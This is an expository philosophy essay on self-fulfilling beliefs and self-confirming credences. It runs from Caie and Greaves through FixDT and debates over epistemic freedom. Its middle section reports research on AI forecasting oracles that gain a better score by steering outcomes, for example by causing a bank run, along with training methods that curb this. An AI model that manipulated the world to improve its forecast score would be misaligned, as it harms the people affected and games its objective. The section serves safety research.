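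Paul Christiano and colleagues used Kakutani's theorem in 2013 to show that an agent can have coherent credences in sentences about its own credences. The agent can know each of its credences to within any margin, however small, but it cannot always be certain of the exact value. This limit avoids Caie's problem, and a person would lose little by it, since people can hardly tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.50001. But the set at 1/2 does not describe what the all-or-nothing boss does. If the employee's credence is 1/2, he will not promote her, so her credence will still be off by 1/2.

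An agent could also have an imprecise credence, which is a set of credences rather than a single number. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgement about such sentences and uses imprecise credences to represent this. Campbell-Moore also finds that imprecise credences make it easier to interpret sentences about their own probability. To apply this to the promotion, we would need to specify what the boss does when the employee's set includes credences both below and above 1/2.

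### Caie's argument for incoherent credences

Caie took a more radical view in his 2013 paper *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence*. He argued that if an agent's credences affect the facts, she should judge each set of credences by how accurate it would be if she held it, and that the most accurate set sometimes violates the laws of probability.

Carr explains the argument with a handstand that will succeed if and only if a person's credence in success is at most 0.5. Her credence in failure has no effect on the outcome. Under squared error, her best coherent credences are 0.5 in success and 0.5 in failure. The handstand then succeeds, and her total penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she lowers her credence in failure to 0, the handstand still succeeds and her penalty falls to 0.25. She cannot do better, because a credence in success above 0.5 would make her fail. Her most accurate credences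 are therefore 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, although the laws of probability require them to add to 1.

Caie reached a similar conclusion about calibration. An agent's credences are calibrated if, for example, the propositions to which she gives a credence of 0.25 are true a quarter of the time. Bas van Fraassen had argued that credences are irrational if they could not possibly be calibrated. Caie replied that this standard makes some agents irrational whatever they do. In a comment on Mahtani's post, he says that someone who values calibration should instead ask such agents to get as close as possible to the true frequencies, which sometimes requires incoherence. Mahtani suggests asking only whether the credences could be calibrated if they belonged to someone else. Caie doubts that anyone should care about this unless calibration is a goal for the agent herself.

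Joyce accepts that adopting the incoherent credences may be a good idea, but denies that this makes them rational. He compares adopting them to taking a pill that makes a person choose irrationally, which may be sensible if the effects are good enough, although her later choices are still irrational. Carr thinks that self-defeating cases cannot settle the dispute, because the coherent alternatives are also unattractive. For example, as soon as the person notices that her credence in success is 0.5, she can infer that she will succeed, and should no longer have that credence.

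Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's standard makes too many other demands. Depending on the sentence, it can require an agent to have negative credences, to be wrong about her own credences, or to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences. Its recommendations also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. Campbell-Moore proposes instead that the agent use her current credences to judge possible ones.

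Incoherent credences also lead to bad betting prices. If the person on her hands sold bets at prices equal to her credences, she would charge 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if she succeeds and nothing for a ticket that pays 1 if she fails. A buyer who took both would gain 0.5 for certain. Coherent credences do not fully solve this problem when the credence itself determines the bet's outcome, and Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent in such a case should not bet according to her credences.

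## Scoring credences for accuracy when they affect the outcome

Under Caie's standard, an agent judges credences by how accurate they would be if she held them. This suggests that when a belief affects its own truth, she should hold the credence with the best expected accuracy. For ordinary beliefs, this rule recommends the credence that matches the chance, but when a belief influences the facts, it often recommends a credence that the agent knows to be wrong.

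### Accuracy and predictability

Suppose an agent has a credence x in a proposition, which then has a chance f(x) of being true. Her expected squared-error penalty is

f(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − f(x))x²

which is the same as

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x))

The first term measures how far her credence is from the chance. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and ranges from 0 when the outcome is certain to 0.25 when the chance is 0.5. If her credence can't affect the chance, she can only reduce the first term, so she should match the chance. If her credence can affect the chance, she may do better with one that differs slightly from the chance but pushes it towards 0 or 1.

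In Leap, where Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals his credence x, the first term is always zero and the penalty is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and 0 at both 0 and 1. Bob therefore minimizes his penalty equally well by being certain of success or certain of failure.

If James's climber has credence x that he will get across, his chance of doing so is 0.4 + 0.5x and his expected penalty is 0.4 − 0.3x. At his self-confirming credence of 0.8, the penalty is 0.16. If he is certain that he will get across, it is 0.1, even though his chance is then 0.9 and he is wrong to be certain.

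That advice would at least help him survive. If the gap were wider and his chance were 0.1 + 0.5x, his penalty would be 0.1 + 0.3x, and the rule would require him to be certain of falling, because a climber who is likely to fall is easier to predict. That certainty would halve his chance of getting across, from 0.2 at the self-confirming credence to 0.1.

### A bribe for denying the obvious

Greaves's most difficult case for the rule is Imps. Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Another n children, in a summerhouse, can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the others has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out to play.

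If Emily is certain that there is a child on the grass, each of the other children has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 1/2, which gives a penalty of 1/4 per child, or n/4 for n children. If she instead has credence 0 that there is a child on the grass, she gets a penalty of 1 for that belief. But the other children will then all come out, and she can be certain of this, so she gets no further penalty. With ten children in the summerhouse, as in Greaves's version, her expected penalty is 2.5 if she believes what she sees and 1 if she denies it. Philosophers call this gain in overall accuracy from one inaccurate belief an epistemic bribe.

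Squared error never favours a compromise in which she doubts her eyes a little. Her total penalty is

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2)

This is lowest at x = 1 if there are fewer than four children in the summerhouse, and at x = 0 if there are more than four. If there are exactly four, it is 1 whatever she believes.

The logarithmic score, another measure of accuracy, would give a different result for ten children. Its penalty for a credence of 0 in something true is infinite, so Emily would never have a credence of 0 in the child, but she would still do best with a credence of about 0.06. Konek and Levinstein (2017) point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that for any measure of accuracy, there is a version of the case in which taking the bribe gives the best score.

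### Evidential, causal and deliberational versions

The drunk driver example in the first section showed that "expected utility" is ambiguous when acts affect states. "Expected accuracy" is ambiguous in the same way. Greaves considered several versions of the rule, modelled on different theories of rational choice.

- The evidential version asks the agent to suppose, for each credence she might adopt, that she has learned that she will adopt it. She then chooses the one with the best expected accuracy on that supposition.
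- The causal version counts only what adopting a credence would bring about. For facts that her credence cannot influence, she uses her present credences.
- The deliberational version starts with the causal one. Once the agent sees which credence it recommends, she treats the fact that she is about to adopt it as evidence, and calculates again. She stops when she reaches a credence that is still best once she knows she will have it.

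All three agree about Promotion and Leap, because the influence in those cases is causal. Greaves used two other cases to separate them.

In Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks arrogant people seldom suspect that they are, so if he has a credence of x that he is arrogant, that is evidence for a credence of 1 − x. The numbers are the same as in Promotion, but his credence indicates his character without affecting it.

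In Embezzlement, a witness has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. The colleague is very good at predicting what she believes, and he had an opportunity to scramble some files before she read them. He predicted her credence in his guilt, and the probability that he scrambled the files equals that predicted credence. Every statement in the files is true if he left them alone, but each is as likely to be false as true if he scrambled them.

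| | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 0.5 | The credence he started with | 0.5 |
| Embezzlement | 0 in guilt, 1 in each statement | 1 in guilt, her starting credence in each statement | 1 in guilt, 0.5 in each statement |
| Imps | 0 in the child she sees, 1 in each of the others | The same | The same |

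The table assumes squared error, a perfect predictor in Embezzlement, and more than four statements or extra children.

The causal version does badly in Arrogance. On this version, if the man starts with a credence of 0.2, he should keep it, since nothing he believes now will change whether he is arrogant. But once he notices that he has a credence of 0.2, his evidence supports 0.8. On the deliberational version, he keeps revising his credence until it reaches 0.5, the only credence his evidence supports once he knows he has it.

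The evidential version does badly in Embezzlement. It implies that the witness should believe her colleague is innocent, because that belief would be a sign that he left the files alone. But the belief can't repair files he has already scrambled. The deliberational version implies that she should believe he is guilty, infer that he has scrambled the files, and ignore their contents.

Greaves found that a variant of the causal approach handles most of the cases well, but every version fails in Imps. The witness could reject her bribe because her belief came too late to affect the files. Emily can't use this reason, because her credence does cause the other children to come out. Thinking longer doesn't help her, since denying that the child is there still has the best effects once she knows she will do it.

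Greaves concluded that the ordinary idea of rational belief does not match the idea that a rational belief is one that leads to the best results, even if accuracy is the only result that counts.

### Different standards for beliefs and acts

Konek and Levinstein accept that Emily would be more accurate overall if she took the bribe, but deny that this makes it rational for her to believe there is no child in front of her. In their view, the calculation evaluates the act of adopting a credence. They think an agent should judge that act by what it causes, but judge the credence itself by how well it fits the world.

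They take this distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Desires are like the list and beliefs are like the notes. If the man read the detective's notes and went back for the butter, the notes would become accurate, but that wouldn't count in their favour.

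To evaluate a credence in this way, Emily holds fixed the chances she now faces and asks which credences would be closest to the truth. There is a child in front of her, so the most accurate credence in that is 1. If she has already taken the bribe, the other ten children will all come out, so the most accurate credence for each of them is also 1. She should therefore judge these credences better than her own, even though adopting them would make her expected accuracy worse. Each of the ten would then have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would rise from 1 to 5.

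If Emily had a credence of 0 in the child, she would consider herself perfectly accurate by her own credences. To handle this problem, Konek and Levinstein add a principle they call Deference to Chance, which says that when her credences differ from chances she knows, she should use the chances to estimate accuracy. They acknowledge that the principle is not fully general, because someone could offer a bribe for having false beliefs about the chances themselves.

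For a single proposition, a credence passes their test when it is self-confirming, meaning that it equals the chance that results from holding it. Only 0.5 passes in Promotion, but every credence passes in Leap.

Greaves had considered and rejected a similar rule, under which agents use their unconditional credences to compare the accuracy of possible beliefs. She objected that its recommendations depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein reply that this is true of every plausible version of the rule, and that the right division is the finest one the agent can make, because it settles whether each of the agent's beliefs is true.

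Carr presents the underlying problem as a dilemma for epistemologists who want to derive rules for belief from the aim of accuracy. If they count the effects that beliefs have on accuracy, they have to approve of bribes and of incoherent credences like those in Caie's argument. If they ignore these effects, they can keep the usual rules, but it becomes harder to explain in what sense belief aims at accuracy. Emily, for example, knows that her refusal worsens her expected score by 1.5.

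Konek and Levinstein answer that accuracy is the standard for judging beliefs, not a goal that beliefs should promote. The detective's notes aim at accuracy in the same sense. But Konek and Levinstein also describe the rules of rational belief as good means to accuracy, which does not fit a rule that leaves Emily less accurate than she could have been.

Joyce's defence is similar. He treats a credence as an estimate of whether a proposition is true, so it must fit the evidence about that proposition, and accuracy about other propositions cannot make up for ignoring that evidence. His comparison with a pill that makes a person choose irrationally also applies to Emily. If she cared only about her total accuracy, she would have a good reason to take a pill that made her unable to see the child, but her eyesight would still be defective.

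The dispute is partly about the word "rational", since everyone agrees on the numbers. An agent who can influence her own beliefs has to decide whether to do so, and the effects of holding them matter to that decision. But if she uses a credence to place bets or make plans, it needs to match the chance, however she acquired it.

### The size of the error

This would matter little in practice if the best-scoring credence were always close to a self-confirming one. Oesterheld and colleagues study how far apart the two can be when a forecaster maximizes its expected score. One motive for their work is the proposal to build AI oracles, which would make forecasts but not pursue goals of their own. Training an oracle to score well may also train it to make the world easier to forecast.

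For a forecast of a single event, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let G(x) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports x when the chance is x. For any strictly proper rule, G is a curve that bends upwards. A forecaster who reports x when the chance is q expects a score of

G(x) + G′(x)(q − x)

where G′ is the slope of G. This is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at x. The line lies below the curve everywhere else, so honesty is best when q is fixed.

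Now replace q with f(x). As the forecaster raises x, her expected score changes at a rate of

G″(x)(f(x) − x) + f′(x)G′(x)

where G″ is the rate at which the slope of G changes, and f′ is the slope of the response function. The first part rewards her for moving towards the chance. The second rewards her for moving the chance itself. If her best report is not 0 or 1, the two parts cancel there, which gives

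x − f(x) = f′(x)G′(x)/G″(x)

For squared error, the right-hand side is f′(x)(x − 1/2), so the error equals the strength of her influence times the distance of her report from 1/2.

This explains why the accuracy rule works so well in Promotion. The self-confirming credence there happens to be 1/2, so the error is zero. If the boss were a little less sensitive, and the employee's chance were 0.9 − 0.5x, her self-confirming credence would be 0.6. She would score best with a credence of 0.575, which would give her a chance of 0.6125.

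Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any credence strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for which that credence is the only self-confirming one, but some other report scores better. They start with Leap, in which every credence is self-confirming. Because G bends upwards, some other report scores better than the chosen credence. They then pull all the chances slightly towards the chosen credence, which makes it the only self-confirming one. If the pull is weak enough, the other report still scores better.

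For example, suppose the chance is 0.05 + 0.9x. The only self-confirming credence is 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 1 makes the chance 0.95 and has a penalty of only 0.05.

They also show that such cases are the norm. If the response function is smooth and drawn from a sufficiently spread-out random distribution, there is zero probability that the best report is both self-confirming and strictly between 0 and 1. The formula implies that the best report in this range is exactly right only if the response function is flat at that point or the report is at the one place where G is flat, and a randomly drawn curve will almost never meet either condition. The errors may still be small.

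### Limits on the error

The same formula gives an upper limit on the gap between the best report and the chance. If a small change in the report never changes the chance by more than L times that amount, the gap is at most L/2 under squared error and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. For the climber, L is 0.5. His best report under squared error is 1, and his chance is then 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, his best report is about 0.95, and his chance is then about 0.87.

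The limit for squared error is sometimes reached. If the climber's chance were 0.25 + 0.5x, his expected penalty would be 0.25 whatever he reported. So he could report certainty when his chance was 0.75, an error of L/2, without changing his expected penalty.

If L is below 1, there is only one self-confirming credence, and the report's distance from it is at most the report's error divided by 1 − L. This second limit can be much weaker. Suppose a report of x makes the chance 0.05 + 0.9x. A forecaster who reports 1 has an error of only 0.05 but is 0.5 away from the self-confirming credence. Her error is small because her report raises the chance to 0.95, from the 0.5 it would be if she reported the self-confirming credence.

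Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by simulation. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts of five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them before the time limit. The average distance between the report and the true chances was 0.10, about the distance produced by moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076. The reports were further from the self-confirming forecast, at 0.15 on average. Errors tended to be larger when the self-confirming forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, which fits the formula for a single event.

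These figures come from randomly chosen functions, and real readers may respond to a forecast much more weakly or in a more complicated way. But the simulations show that errors of several percentage points can occur without specially chosen examples.

### A better scoring rule

Whoever commissions the forecast may be able to reduce the error by choosing a different scoring rule. For a single event, the error depends on G′/G″, which is small when G curves sharply relative to its slope. If G is an exponential curve with slope exp(Kx), this ratio is 1/K everywhere. The error is then at most L/K, so a large enough K makes it arbitrarily small.

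Such a rule penalizes some mistakes much more than others. To keep the error below 0.01 when L is 0.5, K has to be 50. The rule then penalizes a small mistake near 0.75 about 72 billion times as heavily as a mistake of the same size near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues comment that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another. An AI system trained in this way might also forecast poorly where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly strict limit on the error has this defect.

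With three or more possible outcomes, every L above zero has a level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, even an impractical one. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only move her report up or down, but with three she can also move it sideways, between reports that would earn the same score if they were honest. A response function can reward a sideways move by shifting the chances towards a region where scores are higher, and the rule can't penalise every such move enough to deter it.

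Their proof guarantees only a small error. When L is small, the guaranteed error is a distance of about 0.013L, so halving the forecaster's influence halves it. The smallest error a rule can achieve may be much larger, but the theorem does not show that it is.

### Causing a bank run to get a better score

An accurate forecast can still be a harmful one. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, the self-confirming forecasts of a run were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues use a quadratic score that equals 1 minus twice the squared-error penalty. Their formula for depositors' behaviour gives these results:

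| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.89 |

The forecast with the best expected score is that a run is certain. It exceeds the resulting chance of a run by only 0.054, but it makes a run more than nine times as likely as the self-confirming forecast of 0.1 does. A forecaster who wanted only a good score would choose it, even with no wish to harm the bank.

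A scoring rule with a very small error would not solve this problem, because it would still score some self-confirming forecasts higher than others. Since G bends upwards, the forecast of 0.6 could never score highest, but either 0.1 or 0.9 could, depending on the rule. Under the exponential rule above, scores increase with the probability of a run, so the forecaster would report close to 0.9. Reversing the rule to reward confidence that there will be no run would move her report close to 0.1, but the rule's designer would have to know in advance which outcome was preferable.

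### Ignoring the forecast's influence

The incentive disappears if the forecaster treats the chance as fixed while choosing her report. She can do this even when she knows that her report affects the chance, by correcting the report repeatedly as the newspaper did in the previous section.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem *performative prediction*, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. They distinguish a performatively optimal prediction, which scores best when its influence is counted, from a performatively stable one, which scores best when the circumstances it produces are held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-confirming ones. Konek and Levinstein's test for beliefs gives the same answer for a single proposition, because it also holds the chance fixed.

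For the climber, the optimal report is 1 and the stable one is 0.8. At 0.8, his report matches his chance, so the first part of the formula for how his score changes is zero. The second part is positive because extra confidence would make the result more predictable, so a training method that included this part would raise his report above 0.8. Programmers can leave out the second part with a *stop-gradient*, an operation that makes the computer treat a quantity as constant when it calculates how to improve the score. With only the first part left, the climber stays at 0.8.

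Some common ways of training a forecaster automatically leave out the second part. Suppose a system publishes a forecast, observes the outcome, and then adjusts its forecast towards whatever would have scored better on that outcome. The adjustment treats the outcome as fixed, so on average it moves the forecast towards the chance. Under suitable conditions, repeated adjustments lead to a self-confirming forecast. By contrast, a system that tried many forecasts, recorded the average score for each, and kept the best would learn to report 1 for the climber.

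A designer can therefore bring the incentive back by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several training methods and keeps the one with the highest total score. Selecting this way favours methods that exploit the forecast's influence on the outcome. They also warn that a trained system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Another method is to compare the forecaster with a rival who predicts the same outcomes, knowing the chances that the forecaster's reports produce but not the results. If the climber reports 1, the rival will report 0.9 and have an average penalty 0.01 lower. If the climber reports 0.8, his penalty is higher, but the rival can't beat him. Over many forecasts, the forecaster's average shortfall against the rival disappears only if the average gap between her reports and the chances does. This works because the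 rival is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's reports produced. If the rival were instead scored on the outcomes that his own reports would have produced, the forecaster would have to report 1 to keep up.

Prediction markets can have a similar effect. When each trader has little influence over the price, none can gain much by trying to change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in their model the market price then settles close to a self-confirming forecast. A large trader would have the same incentive as the newspaper.

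Earlier work on oracles suggested avoiding the problem by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. A pollster can answer that question, but publishing the forecast may make it wrong, as in Simon's example of the candidate whose supporters stay at home. The climber can't use this method because he is always aware of his own belief.

Oesterheld and colleagues think that a system trained to ignore its influence would probably be safer than one that seeks the best score, because it would forecast honestly and would not choose among self-confirming forecasts to serve a goal. It could still settle on a bad forecast, since the result can depend on where it starts, as in the bank run. They suggest that people could use such a system only for questions with a single self-confirming answer that is also desirable.

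## Choosing between several self-confirming credences

In the bank run, a newspaper that ignores its own influence may settle on a forecast of 0.9. A forecast of 0.1 would score just as well for accuracy, and the bank would probably survive. It therefore seems reasonable for the newspaper to choose the forecast with better consequences.

### Two constraints

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) turns this idea into a general rule. The AI researcher Abram Demski, who has written an account of it, credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas mainly to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, with contributions from himself and several others.

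Most decision theories give the agent a set of credences to start from. Demski thinks this would leave an agent stuck with its starting credences when belief affects the facts. If a magic door opens only for people who expect it to, an agent who starts doubtful will stay outside, and one who starts confident gets in only by luck. FixDT therefore starts from a response function b that covers all of the agent's credences at once. It takes any complete set of credences p and returns the chances b(p) that would result from holding them. The function represents the agent's opinion about how its beliefs affect the world, so it may be wrong. For ordinary facts, b returns the same chances whatever p is.

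The agent then settles on a set of credences that meets two constraints:

- **Epistemic constraint:** the credences must be self-confirming, so that b(p) = p.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the self-confirming sets, the agent must choose the one with the highest expected utility, calculated with p itself.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one set of credences meets the epistemic constraint.

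In Leap, every credence x is self-confirming. If clearing the chasm is worth 1 to Bob and falling is worth −100, his expected utility is x − 100(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1. The accuracy rule rates certainty of success and certainty of failure equally, but Bob's preference for living favors certainty of success.

In the bank run example, if the newspaper assigns a utility of −100 to a run and 0 to no run, the self-confirming forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have expected utilities of −10, −60 and −90, so the newspaper publishes 0.1. But under the same rule, a newspaper whose owner had bet on the bank's collapse would publish 0.9, and its forecast would be just as honest. Oesterheld and colleagues preferred forecasters that don't choose between self-confirming forecasts this way, but FixDT does so deliberately, so how good the results are depends on the agent's goals.

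### How it differs from wishful thinking

Without the epistemic constraint, FixDT would be an extreme kind of wishful thinking. The agent calculates expected utility with the credences it is considering, so it would always do best by becoming certain of the best outcome. The patient waiting for his scan result would become certain of good news. The constraint requires his credence to be 0.6, no matter how much comfort a higher one would bring him, because it rules out any credence that he expects to be wrong.

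The constraint also solves the patient's problem of calculating with a credence he would then give up. A FixDT agent evaluates each self-confirming credence using the chance it would produce. If she repeats the calculation after adopting the best one, she gets the same answer.

A more sensible kind of wishful thinker would judge each credence by its actual results, whether or not it matched the chance. This table compares her choices with those of a FixDT agent, assuming that both care only about the event in question:

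| | Credence with the best results | Chance it produces | FixDT credence and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob clears the chasm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| James's climber gets across | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The employee gets the promotion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The bank has a run | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The epistemic constraint costs Bob nothing, but it lowers the climber's chance of survival by 0.1 and halves the employee's chance of promotion.

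One defence of the constraint is that people use their credences for more than one purpose. Suppose the climber could instead wait for a rescue party, which would have a 0.95 chance of saving him. If he were certain that he could clear the gap, he would jump and have a 0.9 chance of surviving. With a credence of 0.8, he would wait, which is the better choice. But if the rescue party had only a 0.85 chance of saving him, certainty would serve him better, because he would still jump, whereas with a credence of 0.8 he would wait.

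Usefulness therefore doesn't always support the constraint. Demski instead defends it by arguing that numbers an agent has deliberately moved away from the chances are hardly probabilities any more, so there is little point in using probability theory to handle them. That is a good reason to keep the constraint in a theory of credence, though it may not persuade someone whose life is at risk on a mountain.

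### Deliberating step by step

In 1990 Brian Skyrms described a more gradual way of reaching a self-confirming credence. As Hájek explains in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Skyrms's agent begins undecided, with some credence that she will take each option. She uses these credences to calculate each option's expected utility, then raises her credence in any option that beats the average, weighted by her current credences. She repeats this until her credences stop changing. Frank Arntzenius later based a decision theory on this process, and Greaves adapted his theory to make the deliberational version of the accuracy rule.

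Suppose Ann wants to have dinner with a friend at an Italian restaurant or a pub. They can't contact each other, but he knows her so well that the probability that he goes to the restaurant equals her credence that she will go there. Meeting at the restaurant is worth 3 to her, meeting at the pub is worth 1, and missing him is worth 0. If her credence that she will go to the restaurant is x, the expected utility is 3x for going there and 1 − x for going to the pub. The restaurant is better if x is above 1/4.

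If Ann starts with a credence of 0.2 that she will go to the restaurant, the restaurant is worth 0.6 and the pub is worth 0.8. She lowers her credence, which makes the restaurant even less attractive, and she ends up meeting her friend at the pub. If she had started at 0.3, she would have ended up at the restaurant, with three times the utility. Starting from 0.2, she reaches the worse result even though every step looks like an improvement. A FixDT agent compares the possible end points directly and goes to the restaurant wherever she starts.

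To do this, she has to find all the self-confirming credences, or at least the best one, which may be hard when b is complicated. Skyrms's agent only needs to know which options are better than her present mixture. His method also helps explain why players in a game reach an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only her own. Hájek reports that Skyrms derived several kinds of equilibrium from agents who repeatedly adjust their credences this way.

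An agent following FixDT may also choose an unstable credence, such as the forecast of 0.6 if that somehow had the best consequences for the newspaper. Whether the agent could learn that such a forecast was self-confirming is a separate problem.

### Acts as self-confirming beliefs

So far, the agent has chosen a credence and then decided what to do. Demski also considers combining the two steps by treating an act as something the agent's credence controls.

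Suppose a robot's motor runs whenever the robot's credence that it will run is above 3/4, and otherwise stays off. A credence of 1 makes the motor run, and a credence of 0 keeps it off, so both are self-confirming. A credence of 0.9 isn't, because it makes the motor certain to run. The robot works out which self-confirming credence has the higher expected utility and adopts it. Since that credence determines whether the motor runs, the robot needs no separate list of possible acts.

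The walker could decide about her mushroom in the same way. Suppose she will eat it if she is confident that she will, and leave it if she is confident that she won't. Her credence that it is a paddy straw has to be 0.8 in either case, because her beliefs don't affect the species. Her expected utility is −19.2 if she is certain that she will eat it and −1 if she is certain that she won't. She therefore chooses a credence of 0 in eating it, and so reaches the standard answer, which is to leave it alone.

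This sounds less strange when compared with some older accounts of intention. In 1957 Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick", which the speaker normally supports with evidence, with "I am going to take a walk", which the speaker normally supports with reasons for taking one. David Velleman went further. According to Holton, in *Free Will XV*, he thinks an intention is a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. Paul Grice had objected to views of this type in 1971, arguing that if people can believe without evidence that they will act, their intentions look like licensed wishful thinking.

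FixDT suggests, in answer to Grice, that an intention differs from a wish in its response function. A man who believes that he will take a walk usually takes one, whereas his believing that the sun will shine has no effect on the weather.

Weakness of will is harder to fit into this account, because people often fail to do what they confidently expected to do. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, an online post with a similar proposal, treats such failures as mistakes in predicting oneself. But as a commenter points out, a person can know what she will do and still wish that she would do something else. A smoker may be certain that she will light another cigarette. If she would light it even if she were certain that she wouldn't, then only the belief that she will smoke is self-confirming, and FixDT gives her no other credence to choose. To stop smoking, she has to change the response function,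 perhaps by throwing the packet away.

The same test helps with an example from *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020). A man has come into some money and says that he will gamble it away. He agrees that he has better uses for it, but insists that he is only making the prediction that anyone who knows him would make. He seems to be speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide. If he would keep the money if he decided to, then two beliefs about it are self-confirming, and he has picked the worse one. If he would gamble it away whatever he believed, his prediction is correct, and he should ask a friend to look after the money.

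### Predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can have credences about her own choice while she is still making it. Levi (2007) argues for this using bets in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose the walker prefers leaving the mushroom to eating it, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if she leaves it. She can guarantee the payment by leaving it, so she gains by buying the ticket at any price below 1. If her credences equal her fair betting prices, she must already be certain that she will leave it. Eating it is then no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide.

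Levi thinks that rules of rational choice should be able to exclude some of an agent's options, and concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her options while she deliberates. He accepts that she could do so without contradicting herself if she never used these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, but he thinks they would then be useless.

Hájek replies that a betting price is a bad measure of credence when the bet affects the outcome. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would still be awake at five in the morning. He also points out that an agent may be certain that she will choose rationally before she has worked out which option is rational. Someone who is certain that she won't do something may still be able to do it.

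Credence gaps would also extend beyond the agent's own acts. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. His credences about the holiday would also disappear when he started deliberating and return when he finished, although conditionalization allows neither change.

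*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that such disagreements are often about terminology. In a model that defines credences by an agent's betting behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, deliberation rules out credences about the agent's own choice. But a small extension of the model allows them.

FixDT is compatible with much of what Levi says. Before it chooses, a FixDT agent has a response function but no credence about its own act, and once it has settled on a credence, it has finished deliberating. The gaps that concern Hájek do occur. Until he chose a destination, a FixDT version of Hájek would have no overall credence that his wife would worry. He would still know that she would worry if he went to Iraq and not if he went to Italy, which is all he needs to know to choose. Skyrms's agent, by contrast, can't begin to deliberate without credences about her own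 acts.

### Epistemic freedom

FixDT lets an agent's preferences help decide what it believes. Some philosophers think this is acceptable when either belief would come true, but two cases seem to support opposite conclusions. In Leap, it seems sensible for Bob to become confident. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* describes a belief that would also come true but seems silly. A woman has strong evidence that she will use her toothbrush again, because she isn't due to replace it for another month. If she became convinced that she would never use it again, she would throw it away, and her belief would be true.

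Velleman would let preferences decide in both cases. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill, 2016) illustrates his position with an eccentric millionaire who will give someone a million dollars if she believes that she will be a millionaire. Whether she believes that she will be a millionaire or that she won't, she will be right, and she will have good evidence for her belief as soon as she has it. Velleman argues that rules of evidence exist to help people reach the truth, so there is no reason for them to forbid either belief. She may believe whichever she prefers, a permission that he calls *epistemic freedom*.

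Velleman also replies to Bernard Williams's argument against believing at will. The person in the example can regard her chosen belief as true because she knows that acquiring it will make it true. Once her wish has produced the belief, the evidence sustains it.

On this view, Bob may be confident because he wants to live. The woman with the toothbrush may believe that she will keep using it or, if she would like to be rid of it, that she won't.

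Antill objects that Velleman confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. These usually go together, but not in the case of the millionaire's offer. The person can tell from the offer that her belief will be true whatever she believes, but not whether she will be a millionaire, which is what she was trying to find out. Similarly, a student who knew that the examiner would accept any answer would still not know the answer.

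He also thinks that sufficient reasons for belief work differently from sufficient reasons for action. A thirsty person may have sufficient reason to drink lemonade and sufficient reason to drink iced tea, because both can be equally good. But a proposition and its negation can't both be true, so a sufficient reason to believe one must also be a reason to reject the other. The fact that either belief would come true if held is not a reason to hold either one.

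Even if the evidence permitted both beliefs, Antill denies that preferences could break the tie. He compares the believer to Buridan's ass, the donkey between two equally good bales of hay. In a version closer to self-confirming belief, God will create hay on whichever side the donkey turns to. The donkey can pick a side without having a reason to prefer it. If a person picked the belief that she would be a millionaire in this way, her desire for the money would not be why she believed it. She would also have avoided the question of what was true.

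Rik Peels defends a position like Velleman's. As Cormik and Edelszten (2023) describe the dispute, Peels thinks someone who knows that a belief would make itself true is justified in choosing it before she has it. Antill replies that she would need evidence for both the proposition and its negation to be justified in choosing either. But this reply assumes that her justification has to show which proposition is true, when the dispute is about whether she may settle that herself.

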